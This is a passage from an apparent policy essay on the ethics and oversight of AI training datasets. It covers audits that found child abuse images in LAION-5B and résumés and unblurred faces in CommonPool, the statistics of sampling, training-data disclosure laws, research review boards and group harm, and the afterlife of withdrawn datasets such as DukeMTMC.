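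The count of 61 is a minimum, because the volunteers saw only about one picture in 190 and a single dissenting vote was enough to exclude a picture. The search would have missed a photograph taken up someone's skirt and filed under "park bench". The labels also depend on context that a picture may not provide. One image in the kimono category shows exposed genitals and turned out to be a work by the photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, though possessing it would be a crime in some countries.

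Prabhu and Birhane consider it scientifically flawed to infer gender from appearance, and they acknowledge the "moral paradox" of having audited a dataset with models that do so. They released the list of 61 files so that other scholars could deal with them. They withheld nearly everything about the people they had identified, for fear of drawing attention to them.

### What a clean sample rules out

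A board might prefer to inspect a random sample, which works well for common content. If a quarter of the pictures contain faces, a few hundred pictures will be enough to show it. But a sample may miss rare content, so a reviewer who finds none can't conclude that the dataset has none.

If a fraction *p* of the items is bad, a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3 (ln 20). A reviewer who finds no bad items in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad items in the dataset is below about 3/*n*.

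The table applies this rule to a dataset the size of CommonPool (12.8 billion items), with an assumed review time of one second per picture.

| Random sample with nothing found | Time to look through it | Upper bound on the rate | Bad items the dataset could still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 3 in 1,000 | 38.4 million |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 3 in 10,000 | 3.84 million |
| 1 million | 278 hours | 3 in 1 million | 38,400 |
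| 12.8 million | 3,556 hours | 3 in 12.8 million | 3,000 |

A board member could carefully review ten thousand pictures in an afternoon, but as many as 3.84 million passports could still be in the dataset. Reviewing the sample in the last row would take one person almost two years, and as many as 3,000 could still be there. The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item. If a tired reviewer overlooks half of them, all the figures in the last column double.

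A board might accept a bound of 38,400 for passports if the curators also had a good filter, but it could hardly accept any of these numbers for images of child abuse.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The search of LAION-5B started with a tip. Fortune (2023) reported that a researcher had seen worrying keywords in the dataset's image descriptions and had not been able to get anyone to act. The researcher went to David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. Thiel sent the suspect links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a picture's fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary file checksum, the fingerprint also matches similar copies of the picture. PhotoDNA found no matches for any of the links.

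Thiel decided to work out how to find such images if they were present. Checking all five billion links was impractical because PhotoDNA accepts only about five queries a second by default, as Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. At that rate, the check would take some 32 years.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes several ways to narrow the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION had stored a software estimate of how likely each linked picture was to be unsafe, so Thiel sent the links with the highest estimates to PhotoDNA first. The first segment of one part of the dataset produced 27 matches, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are legally permitted to view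 such material, examined the matched images and discarded the false matches.

Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points to find similar ones. LAION's data included a list of numbers representing each picture's content, and pictures with similar content have similar numbers. For every confirmed image, Thiel looked up the pictures with the closest numbers. The Canadian check had to come first because any harmless picture left among the starting points would have led to more harmless pictures. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA.

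PhotoDNA can recognise only images that somebody has already reported. To look for unreported ones, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and passed its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) also gave Thiel access to exact file fingerprints of known abuse images, to compare with those in LAION's table. This method misses an image if even one pixel has changed, but it doesn't require the picture itself, so it can work after a link has died.

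Thiel examined more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside experts validated 1,008. The images were on Reddit, Twitter, Blogspot and WordPress as well as on pornography sites.

The dataset has more than five billion entries, so 3,226 images are roughly one in 1.5 million. A reviewer who looked at 10,000 random entries would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance would have required a random sample of about 4.6 million. To find content this rare and serious, a board has to have someone search where it is most likely to be.

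The result of a targeted search cannot be extrapolated to the whole dataset. The 32 million entries were chosen because they were suspicious, so multiplying their rate by the size of the dataset would give a total that is far too high. The count of 3,226 is too low. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and models trained earlier may have used the pictures behind them. Thiel guessed that the true number was at least 30% higher and could be two to five times as high. Later evidence also suggests an undercount. The Decoder reported that before LAION re-released the withdrawn dataset, it removed 2,236 links that appeared on lists from partner organisations, more than twice the 1,008 that Stanford had validated.

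The search could also reveal very little about another kind of picture Thiel kept encountering, intimate photographs of people who had probably never wanted them published. No comparable database exists for most of these, and a viewer often can't tell from the picture whether the person is an adult or agreed to have it published.

Thiel didn't run Thorn's classifier over the whole dataset. Apart from the cost, even a good classifier is nearly useless on its own when the target content is rare. A classifier might catch 99% of abuse images and wrongly flag only one innocent picture in 1,000. Run over five billion pictures that include 3,226 abuse images, it would raise about 3,200 correct alarms and five million false ones. Someone would have to look at about 1,500 innocent pictures for every real find. Matching against known files produces far fewer false alarms, which is the main reason to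 start with it.

LAION's curators had tried to filter the dataset themselves, partly with keywords. Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that one of their terms, "underaged", is a legal concept that an image model can hardly recognise. Thiel also thought the curators could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if a child-safety organisation had helped them. A board could make such screening a condition of approval without settling questions about consent or what "public data" means.

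### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues combined random sampling with a targeted search. In April 2025 they downloaded CommonPool's smallest version, 12.8 million entries that the curators had drawn at random from the full 12.8 billion. They searched this sample by keyword and with automated tools, checked the results by eye, and multiplied their counts by 1,000. Because the sample was random, they could validly extrapolate to the full dataset, which Thiel could not.

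The automated tools were unreliable. The team used text-recognition software to read writing in the pictures, then searched that text and the captions with Presidio, a Microsoft program that looks for personal details. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and 3.3 million names in the pictures, but many of its results were wrong. It mistook random strings of digits for bank accounts, and the team had to remove cartoon characters such as Peter Pan. They used the program only to find candidates and counted only those that a person had checked.

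For résumés, they searched the text in the pictures for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter". This gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After removing everything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, they had 805. They then looked for each applicant online and found 168, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared the name and at least three details, such as a job title, a city or a year of graduation.

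Multiplying that count by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés in the full dataset. Readers can roughly check the uncertainty, because a count of rare items typically varies by about its square root, here 13. Hong and colleagues allowed about two and a half times that in each direction, rather than the usual two, to limit the risk of error across their several estimates. Scaled up, this gives their range of 136,000 to 200,000.

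The team reports the lower end, "at least 136,000", and the true number of résumés is probably far higher. The 805 documents that looked real would scale to about 805,000, and many of those applicants may have no public profile. Résumés without the English keywords were not counted. A keyword search of captions also found around 14,000 more possible résumés that the team had no time to check.

Two-thirds of the 168 gave a physical address. Some listed disabilities, government identification numbers, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Many of the pictures came from image-hosting services, and 20 appeared on more than one service. An applicant who deleted the original might therefore not have removed the copy that CommonPool links to.

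The audit also found information that isn't visible in the pictures. Cameras often store the time and place in the image file, and CommonPool's download tool extracts this. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. The team re-extracted 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. If those 5,000 are typical, the full dataset has around 29 million pictures with a precise location, and roughly 6% of them also include a person's full name.

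### How many faces the blurring missed

In the curators' own test, CommonPool's face detector found 90.5% of faces. At that rate, about 95 million of every billion faces stay unblurred.

Hong and colleagues measured how often CommonPool's face detector missed faces by running a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's detector had found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 had no face. At a rate of 854 in 100,000, the full dataset would contain about 109 million pictures of real people whose faces the detector missed, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

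This too is a minimum, because the team did not count faces that both detectors missed, or group photographs in which CommonPool's detector blurred some people and overlooked others. A rough calculation from the curators' own test gives a larger figure. Their detector marked a face in about 25% of the random pictures, which scales to 3.2 billion across CommonPool. Of its detections, 76% were correct, which leaves about 2.4 billion pictures with real faces. If it finds 90.5% of such pictures, it missed about 250 million others. The curators could have done this calculation in 2023. Their test and the audit define a miss differently, so the two figures need not match, but both are far too large to call the people in CommonPool anonymous.

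Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20) and would be hard to recognise, but others were clear. The missed faces were also darker and, by Rekognition's estimate, younger on average than those the detector caught. Forty-eight of the 854 pictures clearly showed a child under 13, and 52 came with a name. An average recall figure can therefore hide that a safeguard works worst for the people who need it most. A board should ask for recall by age, skin tone and face size, though Hong and colleagues warn that Rekognition's own errors make such comparisons uncertain.

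The auditors also lost part of their evidence because links stopped working. Every link in CommonPool worked in March 2023, but two years later 21.4% failed. Over a third of the failures were dead links, and in 19% of cases the website refused access. Before release, the curators had all the pictures on their own machines. An audit would have been easiest then, and they could still have acted on it before anyone downloaded the table. This is a strong argument for a review board to inspect the finished dataset before release, in addition to reading the plan.

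### Limits on the people who inspect

Nobody at Stanford looked at the abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the team worked mainly with fingerprints, reported matches to NCMEC, and had the Canadian centre confirm them where possible. Thiel submitted the links to Microsoft's service, which fetched the pictures. This was largely because of the law. As Thiel described it, researchers may not look for such material and must report any they come across. Thiel thinks these rules are partly why the problem remained a rumour for so long among people who used the dataset.

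A university board would face the same restriction. Its members could not open suspected pictures to check whether the curators' filter had worked, and the curators may not be able to check either. In mattmdjaga's Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a member of LAION replied that the organisation probably did not have all of NCMEC's fingerprints. Any serious inspection for this content therefore needs a partner with legal permission and access to the fingerprint lists.

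Looking for personal information is lawful but intrusive. When Hong and colleagues searched for the applicants online, they did something close to what a stalker would do with the same file. They also had to consider that anyone could repeat their methods to find identity documents, though the dataset was already in wide circulation, and that developers might respond to embarrassing audits by publishing less about their data. The team also cites research suggesting that removing the personal details an audit finds can lead a model to memorise more of those that remain.

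### Datasheets and disclosure laws

Most of the paperwork a reviewer could ask for already exists in some form. The oldest is the datasheet, which curators generally fill in voluntarily. It covers why and how they made a dataset, what it contains and who may use it. CommonPool's curators candidly wrote in theirs that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Hong and colleagues confirmed this, but a reader of the datasheet could not have known whether to expect a dozen résumés or hundreds of thousands. Prabhu and Birhane's proposed audit card improves on the datasheet because curators would publish measurements along with their answers.

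Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the market, including an open model, to publish a summary of its training content. They fill in a European Commission template with the main datasets they used, when their crawlers collected data, and the web domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%. They must also describe how they removed illegal material. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before it took effect.

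California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 3111, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the training data. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of items (a range will do), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when the data was collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. Systems solely for security, flying aircraft, or national defence are exempt.

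The law requires the developer to state only whether the datasets include personal information. Even that answer could mislead, because the law uses the definition in the California Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes much publicly available information. Hong and colleagues argue that some information on the open web, particularly leaked records, falls outside this exclusion. But a developer could interpret the exclusion broadly and answer no for a scraped dataset full of résumés that applicants had posted themselves.

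xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has challenged the law as compelled speech and an unlawful taking of trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The duty remains in force in the meantime. The law contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably rely on its general statute against unfair competition. The disclosures so far are broad. OpenAI, for example, groups its data into categories such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

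If LAION had been subject to both laws in 2022 and had complied in full, it would truthfully have named Common Crawl as its source, given a total of more than five billion pairs, acknowledged personal information and described its filters. Its list of domains would probably have included Reddit and WordPress, where some of the abuse images were, but those names would not have alarmed anyone. Even if the laws had been in force, LAION might not have had to publish anything, because they apply to developers of models or AI systems and LAION was a nonprofit that released a dataset but no model. Yet the curators of a public dataset are the people best placed to inspect it.

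The Californian law also has a different purpose. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, its main sponsor, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services". A summary may help someone choose a chatbot, but it won't help an applicant find out whether a résumé is in the training data, and the law doesn't require a searchable list of items.

Disclosure makes inspection possible. Thiel could search LAION-5B only because LAION had published its table of links. Thiel suspects that models with secret training data have the same problem to varying degrees, and would like their developers to open comparable data to public audit. xAI argues that competitors could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

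For known abuse images, a developer could avoid that conflict by computing the fingerprints itself and letting a child-protection organisation compare them with its lists, without revealing where any picture came from. No such list exists for résumés, medical records or unblurred photos of children, so an outsider would have to look at a random sample of the data itself.

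## Weighing harm to individuals, groups and outsiders

An inspection can show that a dataset contains roughly 100 million unblurred faces, but somebody still has to decide whether the dataset is worth that much exposure. Boards make this kind of decision under their second criterion, section 46.111(a)(2), by comparing a study's risks with its likely benefits. But many of the people who could be harmed by training data are not in the dataset, and the criterion gives boards little reason to consider them.

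### What a board may count

The criterion mentions only risks to subjects, but it counts the importance of the knowledge gained from the research as a benefit. A sentence dating from 1981 adds that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations).

Suppose economists want to interview families who receive a housing benefit. The board considers whether the interviews might upset people and whether their answers might leak. It ignores that the study might find the benefit useless and lead legislators to abolish it, although losing the benefit would hurt the families far more than an awkward interview.

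The limit keeps board members who support the benefit from blocking research into whether it works, and keeps opponents from blocking a study likely to vindicate it. Doerr and Meeder (2022), in *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, suggest that the sentence may exist because researchers feared losing vital studies in this way. Their evidence is thin. They quote Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, who saw a "slippery slope" in giving justice too much weight. But Jonsen worried that the good of the community would become the justification for research, so that researchers might sacrifice subjects for everyone else. Doerr and Meeder acknowledge that he was talking about justice, not this sentence.

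The rule does little to prevent what Jonsen feared, because the good of the community already counts as a benefit. In the AI advice that HHS published in 2022, SACHRP complained that both the benefits and the harms of AI research may reach everyone, but boards are allowed to consider only the benefits. A board can approve a face-analysis project partly because better software would help millions of people, without counting the people whom the software would misjudge.

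Boards differ on whether the sentence is a prohibition. Doerr and Meeder, who both work in research ethics, have met professionals who treat it as absolute and others who think "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and allows some attention to group harm. They found little research on what boards do in practice.

### One set of faces and three kinds of people

Imagine that a university team with a federal grant collects 100,000 portraits, with names, from a members-only site for job seekers. The members expected only recruiters to see their portraits, so the information is private as well as identifiable, and the project needs the board's review. The team pays recruiters to mark each face as "professional" or "unprofessional". It plans to release the marked portraits so that companies can train software to screen job applicants.

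The people in the portraits are the human subjects. If the data leaked, an employer could learn that an employee was looking for another job, and a bad mark beside someone's name and face would be humiliating. The board may weigh these risks and require the team to remove the names or restrict access.

The marks can also harm a group. If 5,000 of the portraits show women in headscarves, and the recruiters mark 40% of these women as professional, compared with 60% of everyone else, the dataset presents the recruiters' prejudice as a fact about women in headscarves, including millions who never used the site.

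Later a company trains a model on the portraits and uses it to screen a million applicants, including 50,000 women who wear headscarves. If the model reproduces the gap of 20 percentage points, it fails 10,000 more of these women than it would if they passed at the same rate as everyone else. These women are model subjects, and hardly any of them are in the dataset.

A few months before its advice on AI, SACHRP addressed harm to people outside a study in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It noted that the approval criteria mention only risks to subjects, but that nothing forbids boards from considering risks to other people, and many already do. It recommended that boards consider such risks if they are more than minimal and follow directly from the research, a condition it called causal proximity. One of its examples is a study of aggression in the younger brothers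 of juvenile offenders. A board may consider whether the study would stigmatise the families, but not whether the authorities might later put such families under surveillance, because that depends on a chain of other people's decisions.

The table applies this advice to the portraits.

| Person | Harm | May a board weigh it today? |
|---|---|---|
| A job seeker in the portraits | Exposure to an employer, a humiliating mark | Yes, as a risk to a subject |
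| A woman in a headscarf who never used the site | Stigma from the published marks | Yes under SACHRP's advice, if the risk is more than minimal, but the rule doesn't require it |
| An applicant whom the model rejects | A lost job | Probably not, because most boards would call it a long-range effect |

Ignoring the rejected applicant's loss seems wrong for this dataset. SACHRP excluded remote harms because they are speculative, but this team is building its dataset so that companies can reject applicants. The ban on considering long-range effects may not cover the dataset's use either, since a dataset for download is arguably a product and not "knowledge gained". Even then, boards would have no duty to weigh the applicant's loss, because the main test covers only risks to subjects. To create that duty, HHS would have to change the test as well as delete the ban.

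Better consent forms could not protect the applicant either. Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, want researchers to tell participants about possible group harm. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, reply that nobody can avoid such harm by staying out of a study. If one woman in a headscarf withdraws her portrait, the model still learns the same prejudice from the other 4,999 portraits. *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025) responds to the 15 commentaries on Chapman, Quinn and Natri's proposal.

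A real dataset can misdescribe a group without anyone marking faces. Doerr and Meeder discuss research by Obermeyer and colleagues on software meant to pick out the sickest patients for extra care. The software measured illness by the past cost of each patient's care. Black patients had worse access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the software rated them as healthier than they were. Removing names from the records would not have prevented this error. Correcting it would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

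The choice of comparison group can also mislead. Chiron's *Cases of Group Harm in Biorepository Research* describes a 2011 Swedish study that found higher rates of death and suicide among transgender people who had undergone gender-affirming surgery than among cisgender people. Critics say the researchers should have compared the transgender people who had surgery with those who had not. Without that comparison, readers could wrongly blame the surgery for the difference.

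### The Havasupai samples

The best-known American dispute over group harm concerns blood samples taken from the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 members at the time, whose reservation lies in the Grand Canyon. Diabetes was common in the tribe, and in 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began collecting the samples to look for a genetic cause. The members who gave blood understood that this was the purpose, but the written consent form was broader and mentioned studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

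Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration into the Americas. The work on schizophrenia and inbreeding could have stigmatised the tribe, and the migration research contradicted its belief that its people originated in the canyon. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's doctoral presentation at the university and learned what else researchers had done with the blood. The tribe barred the university's staff from the reservation, and the tribe and some of its members sued.

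In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each on average. It also returned the remaining blood and promised the tribe other assistance. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the broad wording on the form covered the later studies.

Honest consent would have resolved part of this dispute, since donors could have agreed to diabetes research and refused the rest. It would not have protected members who never gave blood, because a published claim about inbreeding in a tribe of 650 people describes them too. Removing the donors' names wouldn't have helped either, as long as the papers named the tribe. At a workshop organised by the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), Daniel Nelson, formerly of the US Environmental Protection Agency, called the case a classic example of group harm (OHRP, *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*,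 2021).

A laboratory that received such samples today without names or access to the key could probably run the same studies without a board's approval, because they would not count as human-subjects research.

Tribal review can stop such studies because a tribe's government decides for the tribe as a whole. The Navajo Nation has had a research review board since 1996 and placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002. Its board treats data about the Navajo people as belonging to the Nation, and researchers need its approval before they publish. The revised Common Rule leaves tribal law in force, so researchers with a university board's approval still need the tribe's approval if the tribe requires it. A Havasupai board with similar powers could have allowed the diabetes study and refused the one on inbreeding, or insisted that the researchers leave out the tribe's name.

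### Groups with no government

Women who wear headscarves have no government that could refuse the recruiters' portraits on their behalf. At the OHRP workshop, the philosopher Daniel Hausman noted that some communities have an authority structure and people to negotiate with, and others do not. Jonathan Herington, also a philosopher, warned that decisions made for a community without clear political authority lack legitimacy. An elected tribal council may overrule members who disagree, but those members can vote it out. A religious association could advise the team about headscarves, but many of the women never chose it to represent them.

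Some groups exist only because a model treats their members alike. Doerr and Meeder note that people can suffer harm as part of a group they don't feel they belong to. A hiring model might learn to give lower scores to applicants photographed in dim light against a bare wall, which could amount to penalising people in cheap housing. These applicants would have no organisation to complain to, and they wouldn't know they had anything in common.

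Even when a group has a name, a curator may draw its boundaries badly. Waeiss and colleagues warn that researchers may use a familiar social category as a stand-in for the people they are studying. They also point out that consultation takes up a community's time, and that making it compulsory could quickly increase the burden. A curator whose dataset has pictures of nearly every group on earth could not fulfil a duty to consult them all.

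However, some features of tribal review do not depend on sovereignty. The Havasupai dispute was largely about reuse, and any curator can promise not to use data for a new purpose without asking again. Researchers can also show a finding about a group to some of its members before publishing it. This is most practical when the data come from one organised source, such as a support group for people with a skin disease. CommonPool's curators could have learned something by consulting dozens of organisations, but the answers would not have amounted to permission from everyone in the pictures.

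### Fair selection of subjects

A board's third criterion requires investigators to select subjects equitably. The Belmont Report objected to choosing poor patients because they were easily available, and web scraping also selects people because they are easy to reach. People who appear often in other people's posts are more exposed, while software trained on the pictures may work worse for those who seldom appear online. Andrews and colleagues cite a finding that pedestrian detectors were more precise for people with lighter skin. A gap in a self-driving car's training data could harm a pedestrian who was never in that data.

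The obvious remedy for underrepresentation, adding pictures of the group, exposes more of the people it is meant to help. Suppose a group accounts for 10,000 pictures in a set of a million, or 1%. To raise that share to 10% without removing any pictures, the curators must add 100,000 pictures of the group's members. The group then accounts for 110,000 pictures, 11 times as many as before, in a set of 1.1 million.

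Curators have also handled representation badly. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to reduce racial bias by recruiting homeless people of colour, who may have had little choice about accepting money for images of their faces. They also discuss researchers who obtained informed consent for an ethnicity recognition study and trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Critics objected because the technology could help with surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Better representation of Uyghurs in that dataset could make them easier to surveil, whether or not they had agreed to take part.

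A board could use the fairness criterion to ask whether the curators have measured a gap before they collect more faces. They can test for one with Sony AI's consented image set. If there is a gap, giving the existing pictures more weight in training might reduce it without exposing anyone new. If the curators need more pictures, the board should consider who could download them, because a set that helps a hospital's software recognise its patients may also help the police follow them.

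The timing of review limits what a board can do with this criterion. As SACHRP observed in its advice to HHS, someone else has usually assembled the dataset before an AI study begins, so the investigators may not know whom it leaves out. A board that reviews the later study can ask them to find out, but the subjects have already been selected. The criterion also covers only the choice of subjects, so it doesn't require a board to consider whether the finished model treats other people fairly.

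### Whether boards should weigh long-range effects

Doerr and Meeder want the research community to reconsider the ban on boards considering long-range effects. They argue that research on very large datasets is much more likely to harm groups than traditional studies are, partly because institutions turn the findings into algorithms and apply them to large numbers of people. They expect refusals to be rare, and they don't want boards to refuse every study that might harm a group or any new review to be paternalistic.

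The ban is unusual internationally. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) draws on reports from legal and ethics scholars about the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries. Eight countries require reviewers to consider a study's implications for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. In ten of the 13 countries that permit it, the rules contain no explicit instruction either way. The survey suggests that research can continue without such a ban, though it doesn't show how well committees consider these implications.

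Review boards can't predict every use of a finding, so they have good reason to ignore speculative harms, but not harms that a reviewer can infer from a dataset's labels and intended use. In May 2022 a gunman murdered ten Black people in a grocery store in Buffalo, New York, and PRIM&R's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research* notes that he had appealed to recent genetics research. No board could have foreseen that particular reader. But a reviewer who asked whether the cost of care was a good measure of illness could have anticipated that the health software would underestimate how ill patients with poor access to doctors were. Asking who marked the job seekers' portraits, and on what basis, would have raised similar doubts.

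The objection that boards would disagree is harder to answer. The bioethicist David Resnik argued at the OHRP workshop that considering groups of people nobody can identify starts to resemble making policy for the general public. Hausman added that harming a group isn't always bad, since it might be good if research drove a particular restaurant out of business. A dataset of police misconduct could similarly damage the reputation of police officers and still be worth publishing. Board members would have to judge whether a harm was deserved as well as how large it was, and their politics would affect their judgment.

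Review boards may also be the wrong bodies to assess long-term and social effects. In the survey by Rothstein and colleagues, the scholars from 13 countries thought existing review bodies were the best place to do this, but those from six, including the United States, did not, and those from three were unsure. Waeiss and colleagues say American boards are already overburdened and their members get too little training, and would rather have researchers take responsibility with the help of expert colleagues, as in Stanford's Ethics and Society Review.

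Concern about political vetoes justifies limiting a board's power, but not barring it from considering harm to outsiders. HHS could let boards require investigators to describe foreseeable harm to outsiders and take reasonable steps to reduce it, without letting boards refuse a study on that ground alone. For the job seekers' portraits, a board might require the team to publish the difference in marks for women in headscarves and to use a licence that forbids hiring uses. Such a rule would correct much of the imbalance that SACHRP complained about, and the economists could still study the housing benefit. The rule would not stop a study whose whole purpose was harmful.

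General-purpose datasets pose a different problem because they have no fixed use to assess. CommonPool's curators intended it for academic research and did not condone using it to train deployed models, but Hong and colleagues point out that the table's licence allows commercial use. LAION-5B's curators had also advised against deployment without careful checks, yet the developers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion trained commercial image generators on parts of it. Andrews and colleagues recommend that curators write a purpose statement before collecting anything and submit it to peer review. This would help with a dataset for testing pedestrian detectors, but CommonPool's curators could honestly write little more than that people will train models on it.

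Even so, a developer can identify a serious misuse and remove the material a model would learn it from. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a language model's training data, and this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, doubling its failure rate. If the developer's previous model scored 30%, the removal cancels only a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking.

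Such a removal would be meant to protect outsiders, since the victims of a cyberattack may not appear in the training data. A board that applied the American test strictly would therefore have no reason to ask for it. The developer could measure the effect on the model's skills without predicting every use of the model. But the scores wouldn't show how many attacks the removal prevents, and security staff who want to test their own systems would also get a less capable model. Without outside review, the developer alone decides whether the protection justifies this loss of capability.

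## Oversight after a dataset is released

A board that can't foresee every harmful use of a dataset might still respond once somebody notices one. In an ordinary study, the board can review the work again, receive reports of problems and suspend its approval, and subjects can withdraw when they like. These safeguards apply only to the team that the board approved, so they protect people well while that team has the only copy of the data, but poorly once others have copies.

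### What a board can do after approval

Yearly review has become less common since the 2018 revision, which stopped requiring boards to repeat the review of studies that qualify for expedited approval. SACHRP expected expedited approval for most AI research that the rule fully covers, so a board would probably review a dataset project only once. After that, the board would depend mainly on the investigators, who must still report problems and ask before changing the study, as Michigan State University tells its researchers. But HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also requires a procedure for deciding which projects need "verification from sources other than the investigators" that nothing material has changed.

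Investigators must report what the rule calls unanticipated problems. HHS counts an incident as one if it was unexpected, may have resulted from the research, and suggests that subjects or others face more risk than anyone had recognised. In one HHS example, an investigator surveys students about illegal drug use and keeps the answers on an unencrypted laptop, which a thief steals from the investigator's car. The investigator must report the theft even if nobody has misused the answers. The board can then require encryption and have the investigator warn the students.

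The résumés in CommonPool would probably meet this definition, though the curators could argue that they were expected, since the datasheet had warned of sensitive data. HHS also treats a problem as unexpected if it is more frequent than the study documents suggested, and the datasheet gave no numbers. Still, requiring that a problem be unexpected encourages vague warnings, because curators who warn of every kind of problem can later say they expected whichever one occurs.

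Boards can suspend or end their approval of research after granting it, under the current text of eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. If CommonPool's curators had needed approval and lost it, they would have had to stop their own research. The board's decision would not have applied to a company that had already downloaded their table, because the company would not have been working under the board's approval.

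Subjects who withdraw from a study often can't withdraw their data. Under HHS guidance from 2010, the investigators must stop collecting information about them but may keep and analyse what they already have, even if it identifies the subjects, as long as the analysis is part of the approved plan. If a patient leaves the exercise study after three weeks, the investigators may keep the measurements from those weeks. They may instead agree to destroy them, but in trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, investigators must keep the data so that the results remain valid.

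This makes withdrawal nearly useless for a photograph, because the curator collects it in an instant. If the wedding guest had been a human subject and had withdrawn the next day, CommonPool's curators could have kept the picture. Sony AI goes beyond the federal rule by letting people withdraw their pictures from its image set at any time.

### A dataset that a board had approved

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University filmed students walking between classes. Eight cameras each recorded 85 minutes of video, producing more than two million frames of around 2,000 people. The team published the footage in 2016 as DukeMTMC, a dataset for testing software that follows people from one camera to the next. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work.

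Duke's review board had approved a different study from the one the team carried out. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only with researchers who asked for it. The team recorded outdoors and put the data on a public website. It did follow the board's instruction to put up posters with contact details for anyone who wanted footage erased, and nobody got in touch. Carlo Tomasi, who led the project, apologised for failing to consult the board "at critical junctures" in a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019).

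The board's conditions were sensible, and the restriction on access would have prevented most of what followed. But the board apparently never checked whether the team was following them, though a single visit to the project's public website would have revealed the breach. The data stayed on that site for more than two years, until press reports in 2019 led the board to investigate and the site went offline on 25 April.

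By then the board could do little more. A university spokesman said that Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data. The Duke Chronicle cites the research project Megapixels, which traced 143 citations of the dataset to researchers in China, nearly half of those it could verify. Two Chinese military academies were among the users.

### Where the withdrawn pictures went

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced the use of DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) through the papers that cite them. Microsoft compiled MS-Celeb-1M from web pictures of roughly 100,000 supposed celebrities, many of them fairly ordinary people. LFW dates from 2007 and contains faces from news articles. The team listed datasets and models that others had built from the three collections, gathered the papers citing either the collections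 or these derivatives, and read a sample of 946. For DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, which had been withdrawn, the sample covered one in five papers. One researcher recorded what each paper had used.

Duke withdrew DukeMTMC and Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019. In the sample, papers published in 2020 still used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times, and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 and 270 uses among all the papers collected. Some of these projects must have begun before the withdrawal, and the count doesn't distinguish them from projects that obtained the data afterwards. It also omits any use outside published research, including use that companies didn't disclose.

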